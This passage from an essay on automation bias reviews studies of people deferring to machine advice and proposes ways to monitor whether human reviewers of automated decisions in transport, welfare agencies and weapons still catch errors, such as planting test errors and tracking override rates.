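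When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In these cases accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance hardly mattered, since people still reversed their identification 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed its disagreement in a text box.

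These results differ from those of the aircraft task partly because the researchers counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at cases where the robot disagreed, but the aircraft figures seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice. If first answers were right about as often as in practice, cadets who had the right answer and received wrong advice gave in roughly 11% of the time, and members of the public roughly 35%. This is a crude estimate, but it puts the public's rate much closer to that of the drone operators.

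The rest of the gap probably reflects what people could check. The aircraft spotters had a guide, while the drone operators had only a memory of a brief image. The operators rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them how often it was wrong, so their deference was understandable, though mistaken. Real soldiers often don't learn whether they were right either, although the researchers stress that their task does not resemble military procedure and that the participants were not experts. The researchers suggest making people think before the advice arrives, but that may not be enough, because their own participants had already committed to an answer by then.

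Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser and then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

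Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared machine and human advice on decisions about teachers' contracts in the Netherlands. In three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever gave it. This pattern did not appear in the third, whose participants were civil servants. They think the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, which happened shortly before the third experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their result doesn't contradict the other studies, because they measured bias by comparison with a human expert, and people can trust both the algorithm and the expert too much.

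The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at an American child-protection hotline, where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could check the scores against other information. The paper's review of earlier research adds that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it.

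A supervisor who distrusts an accurate machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

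### When harm falls but the check weakens

Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate machine can still result in fewer uncaught mistakes overall. Suppose an agency's computer makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 1% of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, leaving 60 uncaught. A better program then halves the errors, but the reviewer grows less attentive and catches only 20%, leaving 40 uncaught. If a faulty update later raises the error rate to 3% and the reviewer still catches only 20%, 240 errors go uncaught.

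| | Old program | Better program | After the faulty update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Errors that pass | 60 | 40 | 240 |

The better program reduces the harm by a third, so the agency has good reason to use it. But the agency now depends on the program staying accurate. If the reviewer had still been catching 40% of errors when the faulty update arrived, 180 would have passed instead of 240. Her attention had understandably slipped, since with 50 recommendations a day she met only about one error a week and corrected ten a year.

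She can also do harm by rejecting correct recommendations. With the old program, wrongly rejecting 40 of the 9,900 correct ones, or 0.4%, would cancel out the benefit of the errors she catches. With the better program, wrongly rejecting ten of 9,950, or about one in 1,000, would do the same. These figures assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which they often aren't. Wrongly stopping a missile attack usually does less harm than wrongly approving one, so a reviewer of missile attacks could be worth having even if she wrongly rejects more recommendations than she rightly rejects.

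### Watching the system

An inspector examines a lift from time to time and can order the owner to shut it down, but nobody watches every decision the lift makes. Supervising a whole system this way means reviewing many past decisions to judge whether the machine should keep making such decisions. It doesn't require fast reactions or hours of unbroken attention.

Road transport regulators can notice and correct problems with automated driving without watching every trip. Since 2021 the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the software handed back control one second before impact. The UN rule for level 3 cars requires them to record when the system was driving, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver did so. These records help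 investigators establish who was in control. Regulators can then demand a recall or suspend a permit, as California did with the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023.

Reporting depends on companies telling the truth. Cruise's report to NHTSA on the accident that led to its suspension left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

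Auditors can do similar work in government. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

A supervisor also needs enough cases to estimate how often a system errs. Suppose a weapon makes 300 attacks without hitting a wrong target. A weapon with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99^300), so the army can't confidently claim an error rate much below 1%. There is no record for nuclear war, and Wiener pointed out that nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity before we had enough experience to program a machine for it.

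The errors must be noticed, too. A crash is obvious, but when someone wrongly loses a benefit and doesn't appeal, the decision may appear in the agency's figures as a correct refusal. When an army records a dead civilian as a fighter, the death looks like a success. Even when an error is obvious, somebody has to act on it. After the near miss over Japan in January 2001, the international rules on collision-avoidance advisories didn't change until after the Überlingen collision a year and a half later.

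A supervisor can monitor the system's overall results instead of checking each decision when errors are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to correct, as in most routine benefit claims. This monitoring can't prevent the harm done by the first errors, which is a much more serious drawback when those errors kill people than when they delay payments.

### What outsiders can see

Transport is the easiest of the three fields to observe. Driverless taxis use public streets, where anyone with a phone can film their mistakes. Independent investigators publish reports, and insurers keep their own records of claims. The main gap is that most companies don't publish how far their cars have driven.

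Armies control nearly all the evidence about their own weapons. Outsiders know a good deal about the Patriot missile system's mistakes in 2003 partly because the victims were allied airmen, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own summary of how a Tornado was lost to the system. Civilians in a country under attack rarely have an institution with that kind of access. In Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, Brianna Rosen, who served on the US National Security Council, says explanations of wartime decisions are already extremely scarce. Even basic facts that the army's own records could settle remain in dispute, such as how long Israeli officers spent reviewing each target marked by the Lavender system. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were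 probably wrong.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could use a list of a weapon's typical mistakes to fool it. But a parliamentary committee or inspector with security clearance could examine the records and publish totals without revealing how the weapon recognises a target.

Public agencies fall between the two. People usually learn of a decision that affects them and can appeal it, while courts can demand reasons and auditors can demand documents. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and Britain requires central departments to publish records of their more important ones. These registers mostly describe what a tool is for, not how often it is wrong or overruled by staff. Officials might not have thought to register a calculation as simple as Robodebt's averaging.

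### How monitoring could reveal a slope

The human role in a decision can shrink long before anyone changes the law. To notice this early, an agency or army would have to record how many decisions each reviewer handles, how long each decision takes and how often the reviewer overrules the machine. It would also have to track what the machine is allowed to decide, such as how large an area a weapon may search and for how long.

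The rate of overruling is easy to misread. In the example above, the reviewer's corrections fell from 40 to 10 a year, and her manager would probably have taken this as proof that the program had improved. The program had improved, but she had also stopped noticing half of the errors she would once have caught. The responsibility measure that Douer and Meyer proposed has the same weakness.

Planting errors on purpose would show what share of them reviewers catch. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener right afterwards that it was a test. If a benefit agency planted 200 false recommendations, a reviewer who catches 40% would find about 80 of them, and one who catches 20% would find about 40. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if managers made it fail more often. Telling reviewers immediately which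 errors were planted should reduce that problem. Armies could run the same test in exercises.

Another useful figure is the share of decisions based on evidence from outside the machine. When the Australian department stopped asking employers for payslips, the share of debts based only on averaged income must have risen sharply, and anyone who saw that figure could have raised the alarm without understanding the software. An army could similarly track the share of targets that an analyst had confirmed from a separate source.

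Expanding a machine's role isn't a slippery slope if each extension follows good evidence from the last one. California's staged permits for driverless cars are designed to work this way. It would be more worrying if authorities kept loosening limits without new evidence, or extended a machine's role before anyone had shown that the last repair worked. Authorities should also record how often they withdraw a permission. If they never do, it could be because the machines perform very well or because the authorities can no longer manage without them.

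People who take a decision back from an automated system may not decide as well as they did before. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. To find out how automation has affected its staff's judgement, an agency should therefore measure how well they decide before it introduces the system, or compare them with people who have never used it.
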